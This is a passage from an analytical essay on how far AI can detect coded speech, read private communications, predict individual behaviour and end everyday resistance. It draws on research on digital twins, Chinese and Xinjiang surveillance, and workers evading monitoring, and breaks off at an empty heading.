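In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Two people had already marked which posts contained coded language. GPT-5.4 classified 78.5 per cent of the posts correctly without help, and 84.3 per cent when the researchers gave it a description of the ways people disguise meaning. It was worse at finding the coded phrases themselves, and missed more than a third of them. People also replace a codeword once outsiders recognise it, so a model that relies on a fixed list soon misses new ones.

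Some Chinese speakers have hidden complaints in reviews of restaurants in the United States. One wrote "newspaper eat", which makes no sense in English but in Chinese sounds like a hurried "not tasty". Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, collected 7,744 reviews in Chinese, including 900 with hidden complaints. The three larger models they tested scored between 0.74 and 0.78 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The models did much worse at recognising which kind of code a writer had used, especially when the substitute was a real word that sounded like the intended one. By late 2026, all three were well behind the best models.

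Both studies deliberately gathered far more coded language than a censor would normally see. In an ordinary sample of 5,391 restaurant reviews, Wan and colleagues found only 19 that used coded language. A model that wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the rest would raise about 160 false alarms.

Political code poses a further problem because its speakers want some listeners to miss the meaning. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist slang, describes an earlier test of an AI model on a glossary of 300 dog whistles, phrases that sound harmless to most people but carry a hateful meaning for a particular group. The model explained them better when the researchers first told it what a dog whistle was.

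None of these tests covers a small language with little writing online. Wan and colleagues also left out dialect unless the writer was disguising something, and their two human annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a phrase was dialect or disguise. One suspicious phrase turned out to be ordinary Beijing dialect for pulling strings. A model could likewise mistake a whole community's ordinary speech for disguise. And if a song has two meanings, a better reader can list both but may still be unable to establish which one the singer meant.

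### Secret writing

Until recently, a difficult cipher could remain unbroken until everyone who cared about it had died. *‘Mixed feelings’* (The Straits Times, October 2026) reported that an engineer, Carter Church, had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. It took six hours, and Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period. According to *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (The News International, 2026), he worked from a blurry reproduction in a 1969 French army journal, so the model had to make out the symbols as well as break the code.

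Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, told AFP that people had cracked most of them with AI since mid-September. The remaining ciphers tend to have too little related material for a model to work with. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, noted that an Anthropic model had solved a 370-year-old puzzle in forty-four minutes, but a reader replied with a link to a claimed refutation.

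Many of these ciphers had stayed unsolved mainly because few people had time to attack them. Church said that historians "have more important problems to solve". A prisoner who wrote home in a homemade code could once have hoped that the censor was also too busy to break it. Solving these ciphers is weak evidence that anyone could break the encryption on a modern phone, which is too complex to work by hand.

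### Recordings without listeners

The amount people say also used to protect them. Matthias Mehl and colleagues estimated in 2007 that a person speaks about 16,000 words a day. At that rate, East Germany's 16 million people would have produced some 256 billion words daily. Someone reading transcripts at 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the Stasi, which had about 91,000 employees, would have needed more than two million readers.

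A language model removes most of that cost. In a separate test of telling AI-written text from human writing, Desai and colleagues put the price of using GPT-6.1 Sol at $27 for 1,000 documents averaging about 750 words each. At that price, reading all of East Germany's conversation would cost around $9 million a day, or less than 60 cents a person. This rough figure leaves out the microphones and transcription, but a rich government could afford it.

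Software can also turn speech and handwriting into text, though not equally well for everyone. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial speech-recognition systems got 35 per cent of words wrong for black American speakers and 19 per cent for white ones. Software now covers many more languages. In November 2025 Meta released a system for more than 1,600, and reported that it got fewer than one character in ten wrong in 78 per cent of them. Colonial district officers who relied on interpreters had nothing comparable, but a person or a model still has to understand the transcript, even when it is accurate.

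Researchers are using AI to transcribe large archives. One project is transcribing 10 million pages of Hebrew manuscripts, and another has trained an AI system to read 14,600 pages of abbreviated Latin from Notre-Dame in Paris. The Latin system recognises 88 to 94 per cent of characters, and the historian in charge told AFP that the work would have taken decades by hand.

AI is getting better at analyzing video. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 model could find a single frame with a planted message in ten and a half hours of footage. Spotting a planted message is much easier than noticing that a farmer is working slowly on purpose.

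### Legibility without standard categories

The headings in La Palata's census left out most of what neighbours knew, including why people had moved, because nobody in Lima could have read a separate account of every life. Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Meaning Is Not A Metric* that language models make this kind of standardisation less necessary. They combine Scott's idea of legibility with the distinction between thin and thick description that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous. A thin description records only what someone did, often as a number, while a thick one includes the context that gives the act its meaning. A music service, for example, records which songs a person plays but not whether she is working or entertaining friends. Until now only people could write and interpret thick descriptions, so no large organisation could use them for everyone.

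*Meaning Is Not A Metric* presents an argument without an experiment, but the results on Reddit comments and coded reviews support part of that argument. The models used text that people had already written, so nobody had to fill in a form. A ruler with such a model could also decide what to ask after collecting the material, and ask something else the following year without a new census. Emeruwa's count alerted the women of Oloko, but people might never find out that a model had searched their old messages.

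The output may still be a simplification. Kommers and colleagues themselves warn that a model might apply one culture's standards everywhere while appearing to respect local differences, which would make the standardisation harder to notice. In one use they propose, a model devises a suitable scale for each situation, for instance from 0 to 3, and scores people's words on it. The score leaves out detail, as La Palata's headings did. Models also make systematic errors. Staab and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to guess that a person had a low income when the right answer was no income.

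A government also has to act on what it learns, and a tax bill or an arrest warrant requires a definite answer. With language models, it can wait until then to simplify its information, and can reread the original words if someone appeals. But an official with thousands of cases might not reread them and could treat a model's summary as final, much as earlier officials treated the cadastral map.

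### What remains hard to observe

Every result so far depends on someone having recorded something. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, and a model has far less data about them. Two friends who leave their phones at home and walk into a wood can talk much as enslaved people did in the hush harbours. They have to make sure that nobody has put a microphone there and that neither will inform on the other. Meeting this way also takes more planning than it used to, because leaving a phone behind can look suspicious.

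Thoughts are better protected, though scientists can now recover some language from the brain. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues reported training a decoder on three volunteers, who each spent about sixteen hours in a brain scanner listening to stories. When the volunteers heard or silently imagined a new story, the decoder produced a loose paraphrase that often caught the gist. It hardly worked on anyone it had not been trained on. The volunteers could also defeat it by naming animals in their heads or telling themselves a different story. In 2025 Tang and Alexander Huth cut the training needed for a new person to about an hour, but that person still had to lie motionless in the scanner and pay attention.

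Electrodes inside the brain give a clearer signal. Erin Kunz and colleagues (2025) used existing implants in four people with severe paralysis to decode sentences the participants only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy. The implants also picked up some numbers when participants counted silently, although nobody had told them to use words. This is the most worrying of these results for private thought, but it required brain surgery and the volunteers' help in training the decoder. Neither team tested people who had refused from the start.

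Lie detection requires less equipment and works less well. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about two hundred studies in 2006 and found that people correctly distinguish lies from truth 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Alicia von Schenk and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on true and false statements that people had written about their weekend plans, and it classified statements correctly about two-thirds of the time. The liars had little at stake, and the study did not test practised liars.

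Even a much better test would wrongly classify many honest people as liars if liars were rare. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical polygraph test of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. If the examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, about 1,600 loyal employees would also fail.

A lie detector also can't catch someone who hides what she thinks without lying. Rosni, the Malaysian tenant, kept her disbelief to herself and may have told her landlord nothing false.

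## How well can AI predict what a person will do?

Rosni's landlord correctly guessed that she would pay a higher rent, without knowing what she thought of him. A ruler who cannot read people's minds might likewise try to predict what they will do. Claims that AI could "model everyone" tend to treat three tasks as one: predicting how a population will respond on average, how one person will answer a question, and what one person will do later. AI predicts averages fairly well, individual answers less well, and events years ahead in a person's life often badly.

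### The average of a population

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that can run on a laptop and uses no interviews or records of individuals. The model correctly predicted which way groups differed in their opinions 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for a conventional statistical model. On new questions from familiar surveys, about 4.5 per cent of its predicted answers would have had to change to match the real results. Using the national figure for every group gave an error of about 5.6 per cent, so most of the model's accuracy came from publicly available national figures.

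Averages are useful for planning. A tax collector who knows that a fifth of farmers will hide grain can estimate how much he will collect, but he doesn't know which farmers will hide it.

### One person's answers

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American attitudes, and played economic games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model what each person had said, except the answer it had to predict, and told it to respond as that person would. People often call this kind of imitation of a specific person a digital twin.

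In the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the best twins gave the same survey answer as the real person 72.8 per cent of the time. When people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 79.5 per cent of their answers. Measured against that consistency, the twins were 92 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. But giving everyone the most common answer would have scored 59.3 per cent, or 75 per cent by the same measure. Twins that knew only facts such as age, sex and race scored 60.4 per cent. The interviews improved accuracy, and a random fifth of the transcript gave most of the improvement.

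They did not help with the games, in which people decided how much money to share with others or entrust to them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. This failure matters more here than the success with opinions, because deciding what to do with real money is more like hiding grain than answering a survey is.

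*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested AI "twins", each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. It compared the twins with 1,784 of these people in 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748. Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The twins' average answer to a question was only about as accurate as a poll of ten people.

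A model can score well on such tests without knowing much about anyone, as Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) show in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. They split each answer into two parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's deviation from that average.

A model that always predicts the average answer will be nearly right whenever people deviate little from it. Among people who had answered the same questions twice, about 61 per cent of the variation in deviations was stable, and the rest was noise that no one could predict. The language model's predictions accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation. It recovered roughly a tenth of people's stable views on particular questions, while their own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent. Further training on human answers made two models worse at this. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality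 tests, where a low average error often meant that a model was describing people in general.

These results conflict with Park's less than they seem to. In Ahn's data, the model did much better on people's support for policies than on other questions, and the General Social Survey asks mostly about attitudes and circumstances that can come up in a long interview. Park and colleagues also tested whether their best twins were merely generic, and found that the twins agreed with the real person more often than with a generic simulation. A twin seems to learn something about the individual, but mainly on subjects close to those the person has already answered questions about.

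### The next choice in an experiment

A model can also learn from what people do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model they trained further on more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They held out the data from a tenth of the participants for testing.

Their measure was the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44 and the original language model 0.58, which means that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent (e^−0.44), compared with about 56 per cent (e^−0.58) for the original. Centaur beat specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. It also did better than the original model on a kind of logic problem not included in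 its extra training.

Centaur could see all of a person's earlier choices in the session and usually had to predict only the next one, seconds ahead. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, doubt that it understands the tasks. When they replaced the instructions with "Please choose option A", it often did not comply (Live Science, *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*). They suspect that it had learned shortcuts from the format of the experiments. However, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that Centaur also improved predictions on later experiments with tasks it had never seen. A ruler might not care whether a model understands people as long as it predicts them, but shortcuts tend to fail in new situations.

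The 2026 study also found that giving other language models facts about a participant, such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses, made almost no difference to their predictions of individual choices.

### Years ahead

For life outcomes, the best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. Researchers used data on more than 4,200 American families, from a child's birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at fifteen. The measure was

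*R*² = 1 − (the model's squared errors) / (the squared errors from predicting the average for everyone),

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the best of the 160 entries scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent would lose a job. The winners did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables.

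Because the six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, tried 484 outcomes from the same survey, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median *R*² was 0.03. For almost a third of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The outcomes predicted best were mostly things that change slowly, such as height (0.62), whether the parents were married (0.63) and household income (0.53). The researchers used standard methods and data on only 2,121 families, so newer methods or larger datasets might do better.

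A contest in the Netherlands offered far more data. Teams had to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*). Some teams used official records on about six million people, and others used a survey of fewer than 1,400. The best model using official records scored 0.59 on F1, which combines precision and recall. It identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child, but 45 per cent of those it picked did not have one. A fine-tuned language model and a version of life2vec each scored 0.57. Life2vec had earlier had some success predicting deaths from records on six million Danes (*LifeSentence*, 2026).

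The best survey model scored 0.76. Most of that came from asking people whether and when they intended to have a child, as those answers alone gave a score of 0.64. Births were more common in the survey group, which made a high score easier, but the survey model still did better when the researchers tested both models on the same people.

Newer language models have not greatly improved this kind of forecasting. In *LifeLong Digital Twin* (2026), four recent models predicted which diseases individuals would develop over five years. With the basic set-up, GPT-6 Astra's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was only about 0.01 higher than GPT-5.5's. The four models' average F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.57 when the researchers organised each patient's information better.

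Most everyday resistance happens much sooner than that, and routine makes the near future easier to predict. In 2010, Chaoming Song and colleagues used the phone records of 50,000 people to estimate that an ideal method could predict a typical person's location in the next hour up to 93 per cent of the time. People are usually at home, at work or on the way between them. Such a forecast is most likely to be wrong when someone departs from routine, as a peasant does when he slips out to a secret meeting.

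### Changing behaviour to escape a model

People may act differently once they know someone is modelling them. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes how Chinese internet users invent new puns, homophones and cultural references to get past automated censors. Some protesters against the government's Covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which gave software no words to match. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, expects people to keep inventing ways around censorship.

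Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can still come true even if people react to it, provided the forecaster knows how they will respond. A ruler can also keep his forecasts secret so that people can't deliberately do the opposite of what a model predicts.

People can make themselves unpredictable by leaving a decision to chance. Suppose a smuggler can take either of two paths and the ruler has enough guards for only one. If the smuggler tosses a coin, the guards will meet him half the time, no matter how well the ruler understands his character. He needs the coin because people who try to act randomly without one tend to switch too often. The coin no longer helps if the ruler has enough guards for both paths.

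### What frightened people leave out

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang describes the authoritarian data problem: the more a government represses people, the less useful information its AI's training data contain. These data record the public transcript, so a model trained only on Rosni's conversations with her landlord would have had no evidence that she disbelieved him.

Yang tested the idea with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and a model that a Chinese company used to judge how politically sensitive a post was. Farrell (2023) reports in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that training on more posts from self-censoring users hardly improved accuracy, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China did not censor, improved it significantly. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian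 Data Problem*, likewise warn that data from democracies can make AI more useful for repression. Law is more doubtful because people on Twitter and Weibo use different codes. Law also cites research in which the added data did not make up for the bias. Both views could be right if foreign posts improve accuracy without fully correcting the bias.

These tests were about recognising sensitive posts, which is easier than predicting what the people who wrote them will do. They also predate today's language models, which are trained on a great deal of uncensored writing from the start. An overseer might have no free country left to collect data from, but it would still have what people wrote before it took power, when they were not afraid of it. This archive would become less useful as later generations developed their own jokes and grievances.

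### Small causes

Some events may be hard to predict even with honest data, because they depend on details nobody recorded. Weather forecasting has this problem. If a small error *e* doubles every *d* days, it reaches a size *L* that ruins the forecast after

*d* × log₂(*L*/*e*) days.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecast's errors double every two days and the forecast fails once they have grown a thousandfold. The forecast then lasts about twenty days. Measuring everything ten times more accurately would extend it by less than seven days.

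Nobody has shown that errors about people's lives grow this regularly, but small events can change what people do. Someone who knew that villagers in Le Chambon had refused to hide refugees, but not that a family would later come to the door, would probably have predicted wrongly what the villagers would do.

Sivak and colleagues tried to measure how much chance limits predictions of births. They simulated people who differed only in age, partnership and whether they wanted a child, then added the luck involved in conception, miscarriage and failed contraception. Even a model given everything except the luck scored between 0.86 and 0.94 for a group like the one in the survey. The real models reached 0.76, so this kind of chance explains only some of their errors. The simulation also treated differences in fertility between people of the same age as luck, though a doctor could measure some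 of them.

### Better data and deliberate tests

A superintelligent overseer could collect much better data than these researchers had. People's own earlier answers revealed more than half of the stable views that the twins missed. Using the same personal records, a simple statistical method that learned from other participants' answers explained almost three times as much of the variation as the language model did. But adding data on more people may not help much, since in the Dutch contest the gains from official records became very small after about 100,000 people.

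An overseer could also run experiments. It might leave a grain store unlocked to see who stole from it, then repeat the test when food was short or a different guard was on duty. Ordinary records show who stole, but not who would have stolen if they had been hungrier. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites evidence that training on people's observed behaviour can improve predictions of their later actions. But once people suspected that the unlocked stores were tests, the results would show only how they behaved when they thought they were being tested. The overseer might be satisfied with that, because the suspicion would deter theft.

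Comparing what people say with what they do would expose some lies. Shops already have a reason to compare the two, because what customers say they prefer often differs from what they buy. *Large Behavior Model* (2026) describes a digital twin built from purchases partly for that reason. If a farmer reports a poor harvest every year but keeps buying more livestock, a ruler with both records has reason to be suspicious.

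In the Dutch contest, asking people about their plans worked better than having years of official records about them, presumably because most people had little reason to lie about wanting a baby. People planning to desert or hide grain have strong reason to lie, so an overseer would have to infer their plans from behaviour. It is unknown how well a superintelligence could do that.

### Detection without prediction

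A ruler may not need to know what people plan to do if he can catch them doing it. The Dutch models had trouble predicting who would have a child, but anyone who visited the same homes three years later could have seen who had one.

In September 2025, live microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and whether people might live to 150. According to Law, a user of the Chinese messaging app WeChat then sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The message disappeared from his phone, and the colleague never received it. The software only had to recognise a phrase, which required no prediction that he would make the joke and no information about his opinions.

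Much everyday resistance could also be detected without predicting who will resist. A tithe collector with a moisture meter could find wet rice without guessing which farmers would deliver it. A camera at the edge of a forest could record a poacher whose neighbours would never testify against him. According to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, facial recognition and movement tracking have already made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously.

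*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) points out that any predictive system has to trade false alarms against missed threats. Detection involves the same tradeoff, but it relies on evidence of the act itself, and a ruler can often check a suspicion by opening a sack or searching a barn.

Prediction matters most when the ruler cannot do anything after the act. To stop people leaving French West Africa, for example, officials would have needed to know who was about to cross the border. A farmer who hides grain is in a weaker position than someone who leaves, because the grain has to stay hidden until his family has eaten it. The ruler can fail to predict that he will hide the grain and still find it months later.

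## Has AI surveillance ended everyday resistance where it is in use?

Governments and employers already use a good deal of automated surveillance, so researchers can study how people respond. In China, automated surveillance seems to have made open protest rarer and arrests of activists more common. Quiet evasion has mostly continued where anyone has been able to check, usually because people learned when they were being watched or because an official ignored the evasion. The most likely exception is Xinjiang, where the Chinese government combined software with mass detention. Some of the best evidence comes from monitoring by time clocks, factory managers and satellites rather than AI, but it also shows how people respond when someone more powerful starts to watch them closely.

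### Facial recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether facial recognition helps local governments in China prevent unrest. They searched almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those with facial-recognition firms. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The researchers measured unrest with a database built from news reports, which listed 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

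Police forces bought more of this software just after unrest, so a simple comparison could make the software look like a cause of protest. The researchers got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest on a given day but which the police do not control. They estimated how much favourable weather increased unrest, and whether the increase was smaller where the police already had more facial recognition. Their main result comes to

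effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × *A*,

where *A* is the amount of facial recognition the local police had bought, measured in standard deviations above the average. At the average (*A* = 0) the effect is 0.92. One standard deviation higher, it is 0.69, or a quarter less. Where the police had bought both the software and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras without the software did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools. The Stasi had needed ever more people to watch more closely, but Chinese police forces that bought the software hired fewer officers a year later.

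Although the weather was close to random, the software purchases were not, and a police force that bought the software may have changed in other ways too. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. A bigger problem for assessing everyday resistance is that they counted only events that reached the news. A woman who stays away from a march because a camera would recognise her may still hide part of her income and make fun of officials at home. If Adas's argument also works in reverse, people who can no longer confront the government might evade it more, and this study could not have detected that.

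### The end of concessions

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, examined how Chinese officials use the information they collect. He argues that a ruler who cannot tell determined opponents from the mildly discontented has to placate everyone, for example with welfare spending, to keep the two groups from joining forces. Once the ruler can identify the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper than placating everyone.

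Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system. Its first phase, completed in 2005, connected population databases to identity scanners in places such as hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. A local official in Sichuan told Xu that the system notified the local police when a blacklisted petitioner, someone known for taking complaints to higher authorities, bought a ticket to Beijing. The police then sent officers to stop the journey.

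The second phase added street cameras in about 660 counties, in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared the change in arrests after the cameras arrived in these counties with the change in other counties over the same years. The cameras led to about 0.1 more arrests of political activists per county each year, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. After the first phase, spending on the police, prosecutors and courts rose by 4 to 12 per cent more in counties with a finished system than elsewhere, while their welfare spending grew more slowly. The shortfall in public benefits was about 60 per cent larger than the extra spending on security, so Xu doubts that the counties had simply run out of money.

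If Xu is right, even people who never resisted had been benefiting from the government's ignorance. They had leverage only while officials could not single out the people they feared. Hungarian farmers' leverage, by contrast, worked partly because the government knew how short of food it was.

The arrest figures come from 4,531 detentions recorded in a US government database, which draws on lists kept by human rights groups, so they omit any detentions that outsiders never heard about. The gap between counties with and without cameras also closed in 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, which would mean that surveillance had succeeded, or that people may have learned to hide from the cameras, which would mean that it had stopped working. He cannot tell from his data which explanation is right.

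People may adapt to AI surveillance. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes people in China more obedient in routine matters, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being monitored and reassess the risk. People decide whether to evade surveillance based on how likely they think detection is, and they may overestimate that likelihood when a system is new. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* calls on democracy activists to challenge this "panopticon bluff". Nandong, in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, argues that surveillance can frighten people into silence but can also give them an opportunity to coordinate if they have access to public information.

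### Xinjiang

In 2017 the Chinese government began detaining large numbers of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other mostly Muslim people in camps in the north-western region of Xinjiang. Estimates of the number detained run to a million or more. The police used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that officers used for entering data. The app had fields for a person's height and blood type, and it prompted officers to investigate people who used too much electricity or whose phones had gone offline. Avoiding the front door also counted as suspicious. Most of the rules appeared to be simple if-then conditions.

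According to a leaked police bulletin, the system listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to what they called education and training and placed 706 in criminal detention. Switching off a phone could itself put someone on such a list, so people could not safely hide by leaving fewer traces.

The checkpoints also treated people according to their ethnicity. Peacock, Bruun and colleagues (2023), in *Surveillance*, cite the anthropologist Darren Byler's finding that Han Chinese residents passed through smoothly while guards might stop or divert Uyghurs. Like the South African pass laws, these controls could greatly harm people even when the police knew nothing specific about them.

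Byler, who did fieldwork in the regional capital, Ürümqi, describes how people tried to keep religious material from the police. Some buried old phones in the desert or hid SIM cards in trees. Others put memory cards holding Islamic texts inside dumplings and froze them, hoping to recover them one day. Many gave up and burned the cards in secret, because they feared that the police would find anything they threw away and trace it to them. The journalist Isobel Cockerell reported in 2019 that Uyghurs sent emoji as a code to relatives abroad. A half-fallen rose meant that someone had been arrested, and a sun meant "I am alive".

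The government also sent more than a million civilians, many of them civil servants, to stay in Muslim homes. According to Byler, they might offer their hosts a cigarette or a beer and note whether the hosts refused it for religious reasons. The visits put observers in the kitchens and living rooms where families would normally have spoken freely, and required no advanced technology.

Nobody outside the government knows how much private religious practice or quiet evasion survived in Xinjiang. Independent researchers cannot interview people there without endangering them, so most of the evidence comes from leaked files, satellite images and people who have left. The effect of the software is also hard to separate from that of the camps. A government willing to detain people on very slight suspicion does not need accurate information, because it has little concern about detaining the wrong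 people.

### Language models in policing and censorship

All of this happened before language models were good enough to read people's messages for the police. In March 2025 Charles Rollet reported in TechCrunch on a leaked set of 133,000 texts that someone in China had prepared to help a language model find politically sensitive posts. They included complaints about rural poverty and police officers extorting money from businesspeople. One text used an old saying, "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", to suggest that people in power soon lose their followers. A filter that searched for banned words would have missed it. It was not clear from the leak who had built the system or how well it worked.

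Later that year the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported that China was developing language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, partly to monitor public opinion. If the models work well, speakers of these languages will lose some of the protection a small language gives. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a user, apparently connected to the Chinese government, who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a tool for comparing Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. These reports show what officials want from language models, but they don't measure how much people still get past them.

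In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that it had no interest in it. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department and said the agreement also excluded domestic mass surveillance.

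As with the Andean kurakas, a government needed Anthropic's help to reach the population. But a government can change suppliers, so one company's refusal protects people only if the others also refuse or the law forbids the work.

Americans have also kept watch on the authorities. In 2025 many used a phone app called ICEBlock to warn one another when they saw immigration agents, until Apple removed it from its store that October under pressure from the Justice Department. People have long watched officials without phones. Peacock and colleagues describe travellers who carry contraband between India and Bangladesh and watch the border guards for one who is careless or open to a deal.

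### Curtains in a Chinese factory

Assembly-line workers in a Chinese electronics factory with 65,000 employees kept watch on their managers in much the same way. Three students worked undercover on the lines for a research project. The other workers soon taught them faster ways to do their tasks, and told them to stop whenever a manager or customer came by. For example, the rules required workers to stick barcode labels on parts one at a time and scan them later. The workers instead scanned the labels on the roll before sticking them on, and one student thought this made sticking them on at least four times as fast. Some lines also used more people than the rules allowed, and sent the extras to a rest area when visitors arrived.

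The factory floor was open so that managers could see everything, but workers could also see managers coming. Output fell when managers were nearby. The workers earned a fixed rate per shift, so they earned no more by working faster. They hid their shortcuts because managers objected to anything that broke the rules, and because explaining a better method took time and required data they did not have. Line leaders knew about the shortcuts and pretended not to.

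In 2009 the researcher running the project tried hiding some of the lines. A worker had remarked that her line would be much more productive with curtains all around it, so the factory hung them around two lines chosen at random. Each line had a day crew and a night crew, which made four crews behind curtains and 28 without. Over the next five months, average output behind the curtains rose from 216.0 to 240.0 faultless devices an hour, while on the other lines it went from 219.1 to 218.2. The estimated effect is therefore

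(240.0 − 216.0) − (218.2 − 219.1) = 24.9 devices an hour,

or about 12 per cent. People sometimes work harder just because they know they are in an experiment. But the night crews thought the curtains were there for something the day crews were doing, and their output rose too.

The evidence comes from one factory and only two curtained lines. Managers still received hourly production figures, so the curtains hid how people worked but not how much they produced. By Scott's definition, what the workers did was barely resistance, since they used their privacy to produce more for their employer. It fits better with his point that written rules leave out much of what workers know. A manager who understood the shortcuts might have adopted them, and might also have raised the targets.

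### Nurses and time clocks

Better records did less for the health service in Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan in India. Government nurses were supposed to open village health centres six days a week, but a survey in 2002 and 2003 found the centres closed 56 per cent of the time. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) evaluated an attempt to change this. A local charity, Seva Mandir, gave some nurses a date and time stamping machine and asked them to stamp and sign a register three times a day. The government promised to cut the pay of nurses who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month, and to suspend anyone who did so for a second month.

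The researchers assigned the centres at random. Among centres with only one nurse, they monitored 33 on Mondays and left 39 as a comparison. They sent people on unannounced visits to see who was there. Between May and October 2006, they found nurses present on 59 per cent of visits to monitored centres on Mondays, compared with 30 per cent at the others. Over the following eight months, the figure was 43 per cent for both groups. By July 2007, the monitored nurses were slightly less likely to turn up than those in the comparison group. A second group, in centres with two nurses, improved for longer, but that improvement had also disappeared by the end.

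The registers showed no increase in the nurses' absences, but the nurses were reporting more "machine problems", and some of the machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. The nurses also claimed more exempt days, supposedly to do surveys or vaccinations in the villages. Only their supervisors could approve these days, and the supervisors either invented the excuses or accepted them. Seva Mandir sent the district's health officials graphs showing the increase in exempt days, but the officials did not stop it. Banerjee and colleagues think the officials could not openly reject a scheme that came from the head of the district, so they kept it going on paper and made sure it had no effect.

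The machines recorded whether nurses were at work, and it was easy to tell which nurse was absent because each had to sign. Nurses escaped punishment because the officials who controlled their pay did not want to punish them. Few patients complained either. Most villagers had already turned to private healers, and many distrusted the nurses, whom they suspected of wanting to sterilise them. The nurses were government employees avoiding work meant to help people much poorer than they were, so their success is not a good example of resistance by the weak.

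Software has not eliminated such tricks. In 2025 India's rural development ministry complained that people were cheating an app that used photographs to record attendance on a public jobs programme. Some had uploaded irrelevant pictures or photographed an old photograph. The ministry responded by having local officials check the pictures by hand.

### Tracked workers elsewhere

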